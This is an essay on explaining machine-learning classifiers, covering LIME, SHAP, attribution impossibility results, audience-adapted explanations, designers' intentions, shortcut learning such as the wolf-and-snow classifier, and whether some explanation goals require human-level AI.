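Choosing between causes is easy when there are three of them and each has a name. An image classifier may have a million inputs, none of which means anything to the user. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method for such classifiers called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It ignores how the classifier works inside and approximates what it does near a single input:

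1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many variants, often thousands, by removing random selections of these parts.
3. Run the classifier on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
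5. Choose a few parts, up to a fixed number *K*, and find the weighted sum of them that best matches the recorded outputs. Errors on heavily weighted variants count most.

The user sees only the chosen parts and their weights. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the explanation listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even this crude approximation of the classifier was enough to show that it would probably fail on messages from other sources.

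The same procedure works for measurements if the program changes their values instead of removing parts. Suppose a hospital's network scores a patient's risk as the difference between his temperature and 37 °C, in either direction. A patient at 36.6 °C scores 0.4. The program tries four temperatures:

| Temperature (°C) | Score | Weight if σ is 0.4 | Weight if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.4 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
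| 36.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 36.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 37.8 | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.70 |

If σ is 0.4, the last temperature hardly counts, and the best-fitting line falls by about 1 point per degree. The resulting explanation is that a higher temperature would lower this patient's risk. That is correct up to 37 °C, but for a patient at 37.1 °C, half a degree warmer, a higher temperature would raise the risk.

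If σ is 2, the line rises by about 0.2 points per degree, so the same patient gets the opposite explanation from the same network. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the simple sum fits the variants. This would warn the user when σ is 2, because the line fits badly. But when σ is 0.4, the fit is almost perfect, and the user still cannot tell that the explanation stops being true at 37 °C.

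*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that chance also makes LIME's explanations uncertain, because LIME learns from a random sample of variants.

Weld and Bansal observe that LIME does not address part of the question of which details to omit. The developer decides what counts as a part and what kind of simple model to fit, and Ribeiro and colleagues used the same *K* for every input. LIME also always compares an input with altered copies of itself. Its explanation could show the man of 24 how much each fact about him affected his score, but it would not depend on whether he was thinking of Adam or Ben.

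### When attributions are no better than guessing

LIME is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each feature a number for its effect on the output. Here a "feature" is one of the classifier's inputs, not a unit inside it. Two other popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case with a baseline, which may be one reference case or the whole training set. Both have two properties that seem desirable:

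- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get by itself.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with these properties can do no better than guessing when used to predict what a model would do if a feature changed.

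The temperature network shows why. It has only one feature, so by completeness the attribution must equal the patient's score minus the baseline average. Suppose the baseline consists of two patients at 36.8 °C and 37.6 °C, who score 0.2 and 0.6, for an average of 0.4. Our patient, at 36.6 °C, also scores 0.4, so his temperature gets an attribution of zero, even though warming him slightly would lower his score. If the baseline patients were at 36.9 °C and 37.1 °C, the attribution would be +0.3, and a doctor might conclude that a higher temperature would raise his risk. The attribution depends only on his score and the baseline patients' scores, which don't show whether a small change in his temperature would raise or lower his score.

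The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any two ways a model might behave near a case, such as rising or falling as a feature increases, there are models that behave differently but give that feature the same attribution. In the worst case, anyone who relies only on the attribution to tell them apart will have a true positive rate and a true negative rate that add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

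The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the case and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and for them the attributions are reliable. Users can also rely on the gradient, which is the slope of the output at that point, for sufficiently small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients may fail even for these changes.

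The theorem concerns the worst models anyone could construct, and training may produce better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of measurements and three of images. They tested how well explanation methods could tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradient-based methods did much better on some of the measurement datasets, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images. The image results are less worrying than they may seem, because each feature was a single pixel and few people want to know the effect of changing just one.

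Defenders of SHAP could also reply that its attributions are only meant to divide up the difference between this patient and the average one, with the baseline as a foil. An attribution of zero is then correct, since our patient is at no more risk than the baseline patients. It becomes misleading when someone takes it as a prediction of what would happen if his temperature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues find this mistake in a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

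They advise stating the question first and then answering it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark on its X-rays. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a reaction of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only for narrow questions.

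*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features that carry nearly the same information. For example, two equally accurate parole networks that use both age and years since leaving school could differ in which of these they mainly rely on. An explanation must then rank the two features differently for each network, give a ranking that is false of one network, or leave the features unranked. A prisoner who asked which fact about him counted most might therefore get a different answer after the network was retrained, and both answers could be true.

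### Whether relevance depends on the asker

A decision has a different correct explanation for each foil. Neither the classifier nor its input contains the asker's foil or what the asker already knows, so it seems that nobody can reliably choose what is relevant without some model of the asker.

When people explain something, they use a model of what their listener knows. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some participants believed that the partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight, and some that the partner knew about neither. They tended to mention causes they thought the partner hadn't heard about.

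Explainers have to choose what to leave out, because irrelevant details change what people conclude. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants were told that the information had been selected at random. People seem to assume that an explainer has a reason for mentioning each detail.

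A fixed rule can be enough if everyone asks the same thing. For example, each refusal letter could state the smallest change that would have led to release. For the man of 24, this could be one conviction fewer or five more years of age, and the letter's designer has to decide which change is smaller. The man needs to hear about his convictions if a clerk has entered one of them twice, and about his age if he wants to know when to apply again. A letter about this network could include both, but if the network had thousands of inputs, the designer would have to choose. So the rule still relies on a model of the asker, which the designer has guessed once for everybody.

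Some programs for planning a robot's actions store a separate model of what a person believes about the robot, and tailor their explanations to those beliefs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this approach, called model reconciliation. Any plan that makes sense to the person can serve as the foil. If the prisoner believed that the network refuses only people with more than three convictions, such a program could give him the explanation that the limit is lower for younger men. It would need no other information about him, but his beliefs would have to be in a form that it could compare with the network.

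### Explanation by dialogue

The simplest way to learn which foil someone has in mind is to let them say it. Weld and Bansal propose explanation systems that accept follow-up questions. A user could ask why the classifier didn't choose some other category, restrict the explanation to women over 50, or see the training examples that most influenced a decision. In their imagined conversation about a photograph of a fish, the user suspects that the classifier is relying on the background, so he removes the background and runs the classifier again.

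This needs almost no model of the user, because he decides what is relevant. But he has to know what to ask, and a prisoner who doesn't know that his age counts won't ask about Ben.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and two co-authors want language models to take more initiative. Over several turns, the model would work out what the user knows and misunderstands, then volunteer what they are missing, as a good teacher does. Otherwise, they argue, people would have to keep reminding the model that, for instance, they don't know any string theory and only want to be able to chat about it.

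Their paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. They discuss the objection that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine, and reply that the model can write a summary at the end. They accept that dialogue is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation and may be the wrong tool if the model is trying to deceive its user. For high-stakes cases, they think methods that examine the model's internals may be better.

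They also concede that language models often don't know why they behave as they do. This seems the most serious difficulty, because a model could judge perfectly what the user wants to know and still tell him something false. A model explaining another classifier can run that classifier before each answer, much as the user does in the conversation about the fish, but a model explaining itself has no such check if it relies only on what it can report about its own workings.

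Dialogue is also hard to test because each user's replies change the explanation, so two people rarely get the same one. Kim and her co-authors suggest that developers use language models as stand-ins for users, though only tests with people can show whether users learn from the dialogue.

### Experiments on adapted explanations

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested a simpler kind of adaptation, using each user's own history to order the explanation of a recommendation. Participants answered 211 of 244 comprehension questions correctly (86.5%), compared with between 63.9% and 73.0% for three other ways of ordering it. This is a large effect for such a modest change. The questions tested whether people understood the information they were given, not whether it was the right information to give them.

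In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model explained plans for construction and agriculture tasks to AI experts, experts in the field, or people with no expertise. Participants then guessed which audience each explanation was for, and were right 49.8% of the time for construction and 62.4% for agriculture. This was better than chance, but many explanations evidently didn't clearly suit one audience, and those for non-experts were the hardest to recognise. Adapted explanations also tended to score higher for understanding than the first versions.

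Language models can also turn feature attributions into stories. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, in which general users found such stories more convincing than the raw SHAP output in 93% of cases. The stories also tended to greatly improve people's measured understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with the model's.

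The better understanding is encouraging, but a story based on SHAP has the same limits as SHAP. For the patient at 36.6 °C, SHAP could give his temperature an attribution of zero. His doctor might then read in a story that his temperature doesn't affect his risk, and would probably find that easier to believe than a zero alone.

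## Whether an explanation can reflect what people intended

A doctor who doubted the explanation about temperature could test it by running the network on data for a slightly warmer patient. But running the network can't show whether its score measures the kind of risk the hospital had in mind. McCluskey's fifth goal requires an explanation that relates the concept the classifier learned to the one people intended. The explainer therefore has to know what people intended as well as what the classifier learned, and those people may not all have intended the same thing.

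### Designers, labellers and makers

Suppose a charity trains a classifier to find chairs in photographs of donated furniture. At least three intentions influence what should count as a chair:

- The designer's purpose: the charity wants things that people can safely sit on.
- The labellers' meaning: the volunteers who tagged the training photographs had their own idea of what "chair" covers.
- The maker's purpose: somebody built each object and meant it to be something.

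For an ordinary kitchen chair, these all agree. But an artist might donate a chair that she built only for display. The volunteers would probably tag it as a chair, and she would call it one too, but the charity has no use for it. A sturdy crate might suit the charity well, although neither its maker nor the volunteers would call it a chair. The description "It accepts anything with a seat, legs and a back" could therefore match what the volunteers meant and still mislead the charity.

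Prisoners aren't made for a purpose, so the only intentions relevant to the parole network are those of its designers and labellers. These intentions differ widely. A parole board wants to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only whom the police arrested again, and the officers who made those arrests weren't trying to label examples for a computer. A network that predicted every arrest correctly would still be wrong about everyone who reoffended without getting caught.

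### What makes something a boat

Makers' purposes may be part of what words like "chair" and "boat" mean, which may be one reason nobody can define "chair" by its visible features. Some psychologists have proposed that the core of such concepts is the object's function. In a 1986 experiment, Rips described an object that looked like an umbrella but was made to be a lampshade, and people tended to call it a lampshade.

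Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether an object's function determines its category. They had people describe the functions of common objects, then checked whether other people could name each object from its function alone. All 17 categories passed, but five failed a similar check on descriptions of a typical member's appearance, which left 12. In the first experiment, 40 people read descriptions of objects with the right function and either normal or strange features. The strange sweater was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves that ended in gloves, but people wore it over a shirt for extra warmth. Participants rated whether each object belonged to the category, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), with 4 for "can't decide".

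Objects with normal features scored 6.58 on average, and those with strange features scored 4.35. Five of the 12 strange objects scored below 4, so having the right function wasn't enough.

The second experiment kept the normal features and changed the function. Fifty-six people read about wedge-shaped things with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, and about similar variations on the other categories. With the usual function, the average rating was 6.54.

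| Change of function | Purpose of the boat-like object | Average rating, all categories | Categories rated above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Holding dangerous criminals offshore | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| Bizarre | Sheltering and moving marine animals | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Usual function ruled out | Collecting marine plants and animals, with no people allowed aboard | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

Many of these ratings are close to "can't decide", so the results are better evidence that function doesn't draw a clear boundary than that people ignore function. Malt and Johnson considered the objection that they had defined the functions too narrowly. If a boat's function is just to hold things up in water, all these objects have it, but so do rafts and life preservers.

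The two psychologists published further experiments in 1992. Decock (2009), in *Artefacts and Categories*, describes one of their items, a rubber sphere with a large suction cup to hold it in place and a team of dolphins to pull it. Its manufacturer sold it to carry people over water, but most participants denied that it was a boat. Decock concludes that physical features mattered more than function.

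In 1996 the psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that the core is the maker's intention. On his theory, a chair is something that a person has successfully made with the intention that it belong to the same kind as current and previous chairs. This explains why a clock can look like a football and why a broken clock is still a clock. A tree's shadow can tell the time but isn't a clock, because nobody made it to be one. Bloom can also account for the dolphin-drawn sphere, because he treats form and function as evidence of what the maker intended, and a rubber sphere with a suction cup is poor evidence that its maker intended a boat.

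The psychologists Kelemen and Carey (2007) hold instead that the function the designer originally intended determines what kind of thing an object is. Bloom objected that intended function wouldn't distinguish chairs from stools, and that someone could make a chair for a museum without intending anyone to sit on it.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people classify an object by what its maker intended it for. In one story from a study by Matan and Carey, a woman made an object for watering flowers and another woman used it to make tea. Adults chose the maker's category in about 80% of such stories, though only 16 adults took part. Barrett, Laurence and Margolis (2008), in *Artifacts and Original Intent*, repeated the test with 108 British students and 24 Shuar, who live in the Ecuadorian Amazon and make many of their tools by hand. In one story, a man made a string object for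 fishing and another man hung it between trees to rest in. The Shuar chose the maker's category 74% of the time, and the students 62%. In half the stories, everyone in the new owner's village used such objects in the new way, but this made no significant difference.

Participants disagreed more than the averages show. Nearly half of the students, and 29% of the Shuar, sided with the maker in half or fewer of their stories. Barrett and colleagues also worry that making people choose between "fishing net" and "hammock" may make a slight preference look like a rule. Sometimes later users, rather than the maker, clearly determine what an object is, as when a congregation turns a house into a church.

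Decock adds the objection that Bloom's theory seems circular, since the first person to make a chair could not have intended it to belong with previous chairs. Decock also objects that some experiments suggest people don't always classify an object by what its maker intended, even when they know the intention. Critics also argue that people classify differently for different tasks, which is consistent with the charity's interest in crates.

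Makers' intentions have some influence on everyday categories, but how much is unsettled. A classifier that works from photographs can use those intentions only indirectly. If a potter makes one vessel for flowers and another of the same shape for tea, their photographs could be identical, and the classifier would then have to give both the same answer. Even a complete explanation of that classifier would leave out the difference in purpose, however much people cared about it. Malt and Johnson's results make this problem less serious for most objects, because people also rely heavily on familiar form.

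### Whether a trained network contains anyone's plan

A classifier is also something people make for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software as a candidate for an artifact in this sense. We might therefore hope to find the designer's purpose by taking the classifier apart, as an engineer can often work out what an unfamiliar machine is for.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a related way of thinking the design stance. For example, we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing its mechanism, by assuming it works as its designer intended. Psychologists borrowed the term for theories such as Kelemen and Carey's. But Barrett and colleagues point out that Dennett didn't think designers decide what a thing is. He regarded the inventor as just another user, whose intentions become "of mere historical interest" if other people find a better use.

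The design stance works well on ordinary software because programmers leave traces of their plans in the source code. A programmer who wrote the simplified parole rule might name two variables `convictions` and `age_in_decades`, and add a comment saying that the board wants to be more lenient to older men. A compiler then translates the source code into machine instructions, which usually leave out the comment and the names and contain only operations on numbered places in memory.

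In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares trained networks to compiled programs. The parameters correspond to the compiled instructions, the architecture to the machine that runs them, and the activations to the contents of memory. A statement such as *y* = *x* + 5 means little until we know what *x* and *y* are. To understand a compiled program, someone has to work out how to divide its memory into variables, then what each one represents. Olah thinks researchers face nearly the same task with a network, and that it will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

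The comparison between networks and programs is encouraging in one respect. Nobody can test a program on every possible input, but a reverse engineer doesn't need to, because the instructions are a finite description of what the program does with any input. A network's parameters are likewise a finite description of what the network does.

The variables in a compiled program once had names. If a reverse engineer guesses that some place in memory holds a prisoner's age, the programmer could confirm whether that was the intended meaning. Nobody named the parole network's unit *h₁* or decided what it should represent, so "a long record for one's age" can accurately describe what makes the unit active, but it can't recover what someone intended. Olah allows for this when he looks for a definition of "feature" that would include features people don't understand.

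We can recover a plan from a thing only if somebody's plan shaped its parts. The designers of a network planned its architecture and training, but not the values of its parameters, so analyzing those values won't reveal a plan behind them.

One reply is that parts of a network can have functions even if nobody designed them, as organs do. Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped well. Dennett applied the design stance to living things on these grounds. Training similarly preserves whatever reduces the error on the examples, so we can ask what a unit contributes to reducing it. However, the unit's function in this sense is to help match the recorded answers, which may not be what the network's developers wanted.

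A second reply is that the designers did put their intentions into the network, through the training data. McCluskey held that we can in principle trace a network's criteria back to people's choices of training examples, though often not in practice. For example, the parole network's weight of 0.7 fell by 0.013 because a record showed that a man hadn't reoffended, and somebody had chosen to train on such records.

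Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues make a similar point about alignment in *You Are What You Eat* (2025). They define alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. They argue that most current methods shape the data, such as example instructions with good answers or people's preferences between two answers. The data then shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves in new situations.

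The second reply seems right, but it makes the explainer's job harder. The data contain the designers' deliberate choices along with many accidents, and the network doesn't store them separately. To tell the choices from the accidents, somebody has to find out how and why people collected the examples.

### Many rules for the same labels

A finite set of examples also leaves open what the labellers meant. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who had never added a number as large as 57. He then defined an operation called "quus", in which *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has done fits both addition and quus. Kripke asked what makes it true that they meant addition by "plus", so that their answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

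Kripke considered the answer that the person is disposed to say 125. He objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would say doesn't determine what they ought to say, given what they meant.

Only part of this puzzle remains for a trained classifier. We can find out what a network does with 68 and 57 by running it, so its learned concept is as definite as its parameters. But we still don't know whether an answer of 5 is an error. Kripke argued that whether any machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer meant it to do, and we can't determine that from its physical parts.

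An enormous number of rules can fit the same set of labels. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible inputs. If we label 10,000 of them, 2 to the power 1,038,576 classifiers match every label, because each remaining input could get either label. Most of these classifiers are as peculiar as quus, and training tends not to produce them, but several natural rules may remain. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, following earlier work, call this underspecification. Networks can fit the training data equally well but solve the problem in different ways, and so behave differently on other data.

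More examples help if they include cases where the rules disagree, but even then training may not choose the intended rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain why with a result from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It concerns Bayesian inference, a method that gives each region of possible parameter values a probability based on how well it fits the data. With *n* examples, the method approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

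*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*

Here the loss is the average error per example, and λ measures the solution's complexity. In a made-up example, a shortcut has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and the intended rule has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50.

| Examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,461 | Shortcut |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 | Intended rule |

The intended rule fits the data better throughout, but Bayesian inference favors it only after about 43,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, though they cite experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to how networks develop. The calculation shows how a network could learn a wrong rule even when the intended rule fits its training data better, but not how often this happens in practice.

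They also quote Watanabe's warning that checking a network's parameters can't show whether the network learned what its designer intended, because no parameter has a unique role. This obstacle applies to single parameters, and researchers may get past it by identifying larger structures. They would still need to know the designer's intention to compare it with what they found.

### Wolves, snow and other shortcuts

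The snow-detecting network that Freiesleben mentions comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. All 20 labels therefore fit both the rule "It's a wolf" and the rule "There's snow". On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or position.

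They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Next they saw explanations from LIME, the method that fits a simple rule near one case. These explanations highlighted the patches of snow.

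| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations were clearly useful, although there was no comparison group and the students may have looked harder the second time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a later study of huskies and wolves that dealt with this by showing a control group a highlighted image unrelated to the classifier. With every method tested, people who saw real explanations became better than the control group at predicting the classifier's answers.

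The participants in these experiments used knowledge that no explanation contained. LIME highlighted the snow but did not mark it as a mistake. The students recognised the mistake because they knew that "wolf" means an animal, and that a wolf is still a wolf when there is no snow. If the designers had wanted to sort photographs by season, the same highlighted patches would have been reassuring.

The textbook also describes a test with types of leaf that participants couldn't tell apart at first. The highlighted regions again helped them predict the classifier's answers. But someone who knows nothing about leaves can't tell whether the highlighted vein is what botanists use or an accident of the data. The participants were learning the classifier's concept without being able to compare it with the intended one.

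Classifiers can also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% from the other. A network could identify which system an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy, so it could do well partly by recognising the hospital. A network trained on images from both systems ranked a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one about 93% of the time on new images from those systems. This fell to about 82% on images from a third hospital system.

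Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed people and image classifiers pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22% of the time. ResNet-50 had learned to classify normal photographs very well using a rule that the people who labelled its training images would hardly have recognised as their own.

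That difference has since become much smaller. In 2023 a Google team reported that a network with 22 billion parameters classified by shape rather than texture 87% of the time. So networks don't have to rely on texture, and larger ones may come closer to people's concepts without being trained specifically to do so. But Geirhos and colleagues could measure the difference only because they had thought of it and made pictures to test it. A classifier may also differ from what people intended in ways nobody has thought to test.

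### Orange hair and reoffending

Everyone agrees about the intended concept in the example of wolves and snow. McCluskey's network that rates orange-haired people as more likely to reoffend than bald people is a harder case. He thought the rating could come from a subtle bias in the choice of examples, or the network could have found a valuable indicator. He wrote that deciding between these required more knowledge of the human mind than AI systems had at the time.

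A faithful explanation can show that hair affects the score. We could test this by changing only the hair in a prisoner's record and running the network again. But the result wouldn't settle whether the explanation reflects what people intended. If the police rearrested 440 of 1,000 orange-haired prisoners after their release, and 230 of 1,000 bald ones, at least four different histories could have produced these figures.

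| What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Bald prisoners are older, and older people reoffend less | Comparing people of the same age |
| Equal numbers reoffend, but the police watch orange-haired people more closely | Evidence of crime that doesn't come from arrests, such as confidential surveys |
| A clerk took the orange-haired people's records mostly from a high-security prison | A fresh sample from all prisons |
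| Members of a violent gang dye their hair orange | Information about the gang |

In the age history, half of young prisoners and a fifth of older ones might be rearrested, whatever their hair. If 800 of the orange-haired prisoners are young, we expect 400 + 40 = 440 rearrests among them. If only 100 of the bald ones are young, we expect 50 + 180 = 230. Hair then predicts rearrest quite well, but it adds nothing once we know a prisoner's age. Hair might also be a proxy for sex, since McCluskey noticed that image searches for "orange hair" returned very uneven numbers of men and women.

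In the policing history, 500 people in each group reoffend. The police catch 440 (88%) of the orange-haired offenders and 230 (46%) of the bald ones. If the records contain only hair and arrests, they are identical to those in the age history.

A training program given the same records and the same starting random numbers produces the same network. The four histories could therefore lead to the same network, and even a perfect explanation of it would be compatible with all of them. This is true whatever the size of the network or the skill of the explainer, because the facts that distinguish the histories are about prisons, police and hair dye.

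Most of those facts are not about the human mind in any deep sense. A statistician with access to the prisons could check the ages and take a new sample. Surveys of offenders are less reliable, because people may lie about their crimes. The gang example best fits McCluskey's remark, since orange hair is informative there only because of what people mean by it. An investigator who didn't understand why anyone would want to display gang membership might dismiss the pattern as noise.

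Suppose the investigation finds that the gang exists and that orange hair is a real indicator. The parole board still has to decide whether to use it. A prisoner who dyed his hair for a school reunion would stay in prison because of what other people with orange hair do. The board may accept this if its only purpose is to prevent as many crimes as possible, but not if it means to judge each prisoner by his own conduct. Members may disagree, or may never have considered the question, and then there is no settled intention for an explanation to reflect. McCluskey felt that something was wrong with expecting machine learning researchers to resolve such controversies, but he wasn't sure who would handle them better.

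### The effability principle

One reply to McCluskey's essay linked to a different account of what people hope to understand, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, called the effability principle. The principle is that the more insight we have into the deep structure of an AI's thinking, the more likely we are to align it. This insight means knowing how the thinking divides into parts with different roles.

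The standard example is expected utility from decision theory, which separates what an agent wants (a utility function, which gives each outcome a value) from what it believes (a probability for each outcome). If a robot reaches for some cheese and finds it too high, it can keep wanting the cheese and change only its beliefs about how to get it. Without this separation, it might seem that anything about the robot, including its goals, could have to change before it tried something else. Similarly, a chess program could have a fixed and understandable preference for winning while its estimates of which moves win became better than any person's.

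The parole decision can be divided in the same way. Let *p* be the probability that a prisoner will reoffend. If the board thinks that releasing someone who reoffends is four times as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't, the expected harm of release is 4*p* and that of detention is 1 − *p*. It should refuse parole when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 0.2. People can then discuss how bad detention is, and so whether 0.2 is the right threshold, separately from whether hair predicts crime. The toy parole network gives only one score, which mixes the two questions.

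This requirement is separate from McCluskey's fifth goal. A network could keep its probabilities and costs apart and still predict arrests when the board cared about crimes. And the students understood the wolf classifier's mistake without learning anything about how its computation divided into parts. But separating probabilities from costs makes it easier to compare a network with what people intended, because it isolates the number that represents what the board values.

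It is uncertain whether trained networks separate probabilities from utilities this neatly. Supporters of the principle cite theorems showing that sufficiently consistent behaviour can be described as following some utility function and set of probabilities. They argue that a capable system will probably end up with something like a utility function, and that its designers should build it in deliberately rather than leave it somewhere unknown. But the theorems concern behaviour, and a network could behave as if it weighed 4*p* against 1 − *p* without any unit or group of units that represented *p*.

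The main rival is the supervisability principle. Its supporters argue that designers should match a system's behaviour to people's as closely as possible, rather than matching smaller parts, because only behaviour can be compared directly. The wolf classifier shows the weakness of relying on matching behaviour alone, since it matched people's labels on all 20 of its training photographs.

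## Which goals would take human-level understanding

The students who noticed the wolf classifier's flaw used knowledge of wolves that wasn't in LIME's explanations. McCluskey claimed that meeting some of his five goals would be at least as hard as creating human-level AI. To test this claim, we need to work out how much knowledge of people each goal requires and who must have it.

### What "at least as hard" means

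Computer scientists compare the difficulty of two problems by reduction. For example, sorting a pile of exam papers by mark is at least as hard as finding the best paper, because anyone who has sorted the pile can take the best paper off the top. Similarly, McCluskey's claim is true of a goal if anyone with a method for meeting it for every classifier could use that method to build a human-level AI with little extra work. Showing that the goal takes intelligence isn't enough, because chess takes intelligence in people, but nobody could turn a chess program into a human-level AI.

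Some goals are out of reach for other reasons. No notation can describe every ten-feature classifier in fewer than 1,024 bits, so that task is impossible for people and machines alike. Other problems are intractable, meaning that a computer could solve them in principle, but the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. A human-level AI wouldn't remove either obstacle. It would help with things that people do easily but programmers have struggled to automate, such as noticing that an apology is insincere.

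### Who has to understand

Human-level understanding means grasping people's concepts, purposes and circumstances as well as an ordinary adult does. An explanation can depend on this understanding even if no machine has it. Neither the wolf classifier nor LIME had it, but the explanations worked because the students did.

Sometimes the audience needs exceptional expertise to learn from an explanation. Schut and colleagues suspected that only world champions could learn from AlphaZero's chess lessons, though neither AlphaZero nor the procedure that selected the lessons understood people.

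A simple program can explain a classifier if an expert audience does the hard part. McCluskey's claim is more plausible for a machine that has to explain any classifier to ordinary people without their help.

### The argument for each goal

Finding tidy notation, or an explanation small enough for working memory, takes almost no knowledge of people. The algorithm that produced the three-rule list for predicting re-arrest only counted errors and rules. Somebody still has to know which terms the audience can treat as single chunks, but a researcher can find that out by testing the audience. The strictest version of the notation goal is to find the shortest description of everything the program is given. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do this, which rules out a human-level AI as well.

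Translation into ordinary language is different, because the problem of recognizing what a photograph shows can be reduced to checking a translation. Suppose a program could correctly report, for any classifier and any description in ordinary English, whether the description was lossless. We could use it to find out whether photograph 17 shows a chair. We would write a trivial classifier that accepts only photograph 17, and submit it with the description "It accepts photograph 17 if that photograph shows a chair, and accepts nothing else." This description is lossless only if the photograph shows a chair.

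The same trick works for any yes-or-no question we can put into English, including whether a message would comfort someone who has just lost a job. We could also use the checker to hold a conversation, spelling out each reply one letter at a time by asking whether any sensible reply to our last remark begins with "a", then with "b", and so on. The checker is therefore at least as hard to build as a machine that converses as sensibly as people do.

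A checker needs human-level understanding only if it must accept every English description. A program can easily test "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" without understanding people. A translator that used only such phrases would be much easier to build, but it could never produce "It accepts chairs".

Leaving out what doesn't matter takes little understanding if the person asking states the context, but often they don't. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) gives the example of a child who has eaten his brother's share of dessert. When his mother asks why, "Because I was hungry" is true, but she wants him to justify leaving none for his brother. "Because he stole a sausage from me first!" is a much better answer, and choosing it takes some grasp of fairness between brothers.

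An explainer that could choose the right context for every question in every situation would need to know about nearly everything people care about. This argument is weaker than the reduction for translation. It shows that the explainer would need human-level understanding, but not that anyone could extract that understanding and use it for something else. Sarkar suggests that users of very large models may need a new form of language or interaction to specify what they are asking about, which would leave the choice of context to them.

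A similar reduction applies to the goal of finding where a classifier departs from what people intended. Suppose an explainer could determine, for any input, whether the classifier's answer departs from that intention. We could reverse those answers, and the corrected classifier would always do what people intended. If it were meant to pick out good replies to any message, we would again have most of a machine that converses as well as people do.

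A less demanding goal is to describe what the classifier responds to and let the audience compare that with what they intended, as LIME did for the wolf classifier. Even human-level understanding may not be enough for the full goal, because the evidence may not show what people intended, and they may never have decided.

### What people can say about their own concepts

People have human-level understanding by definition, so we can check which goals they meet when they explain themselves. They do badly at lossless translation, as failed attempts to define "chair" show.

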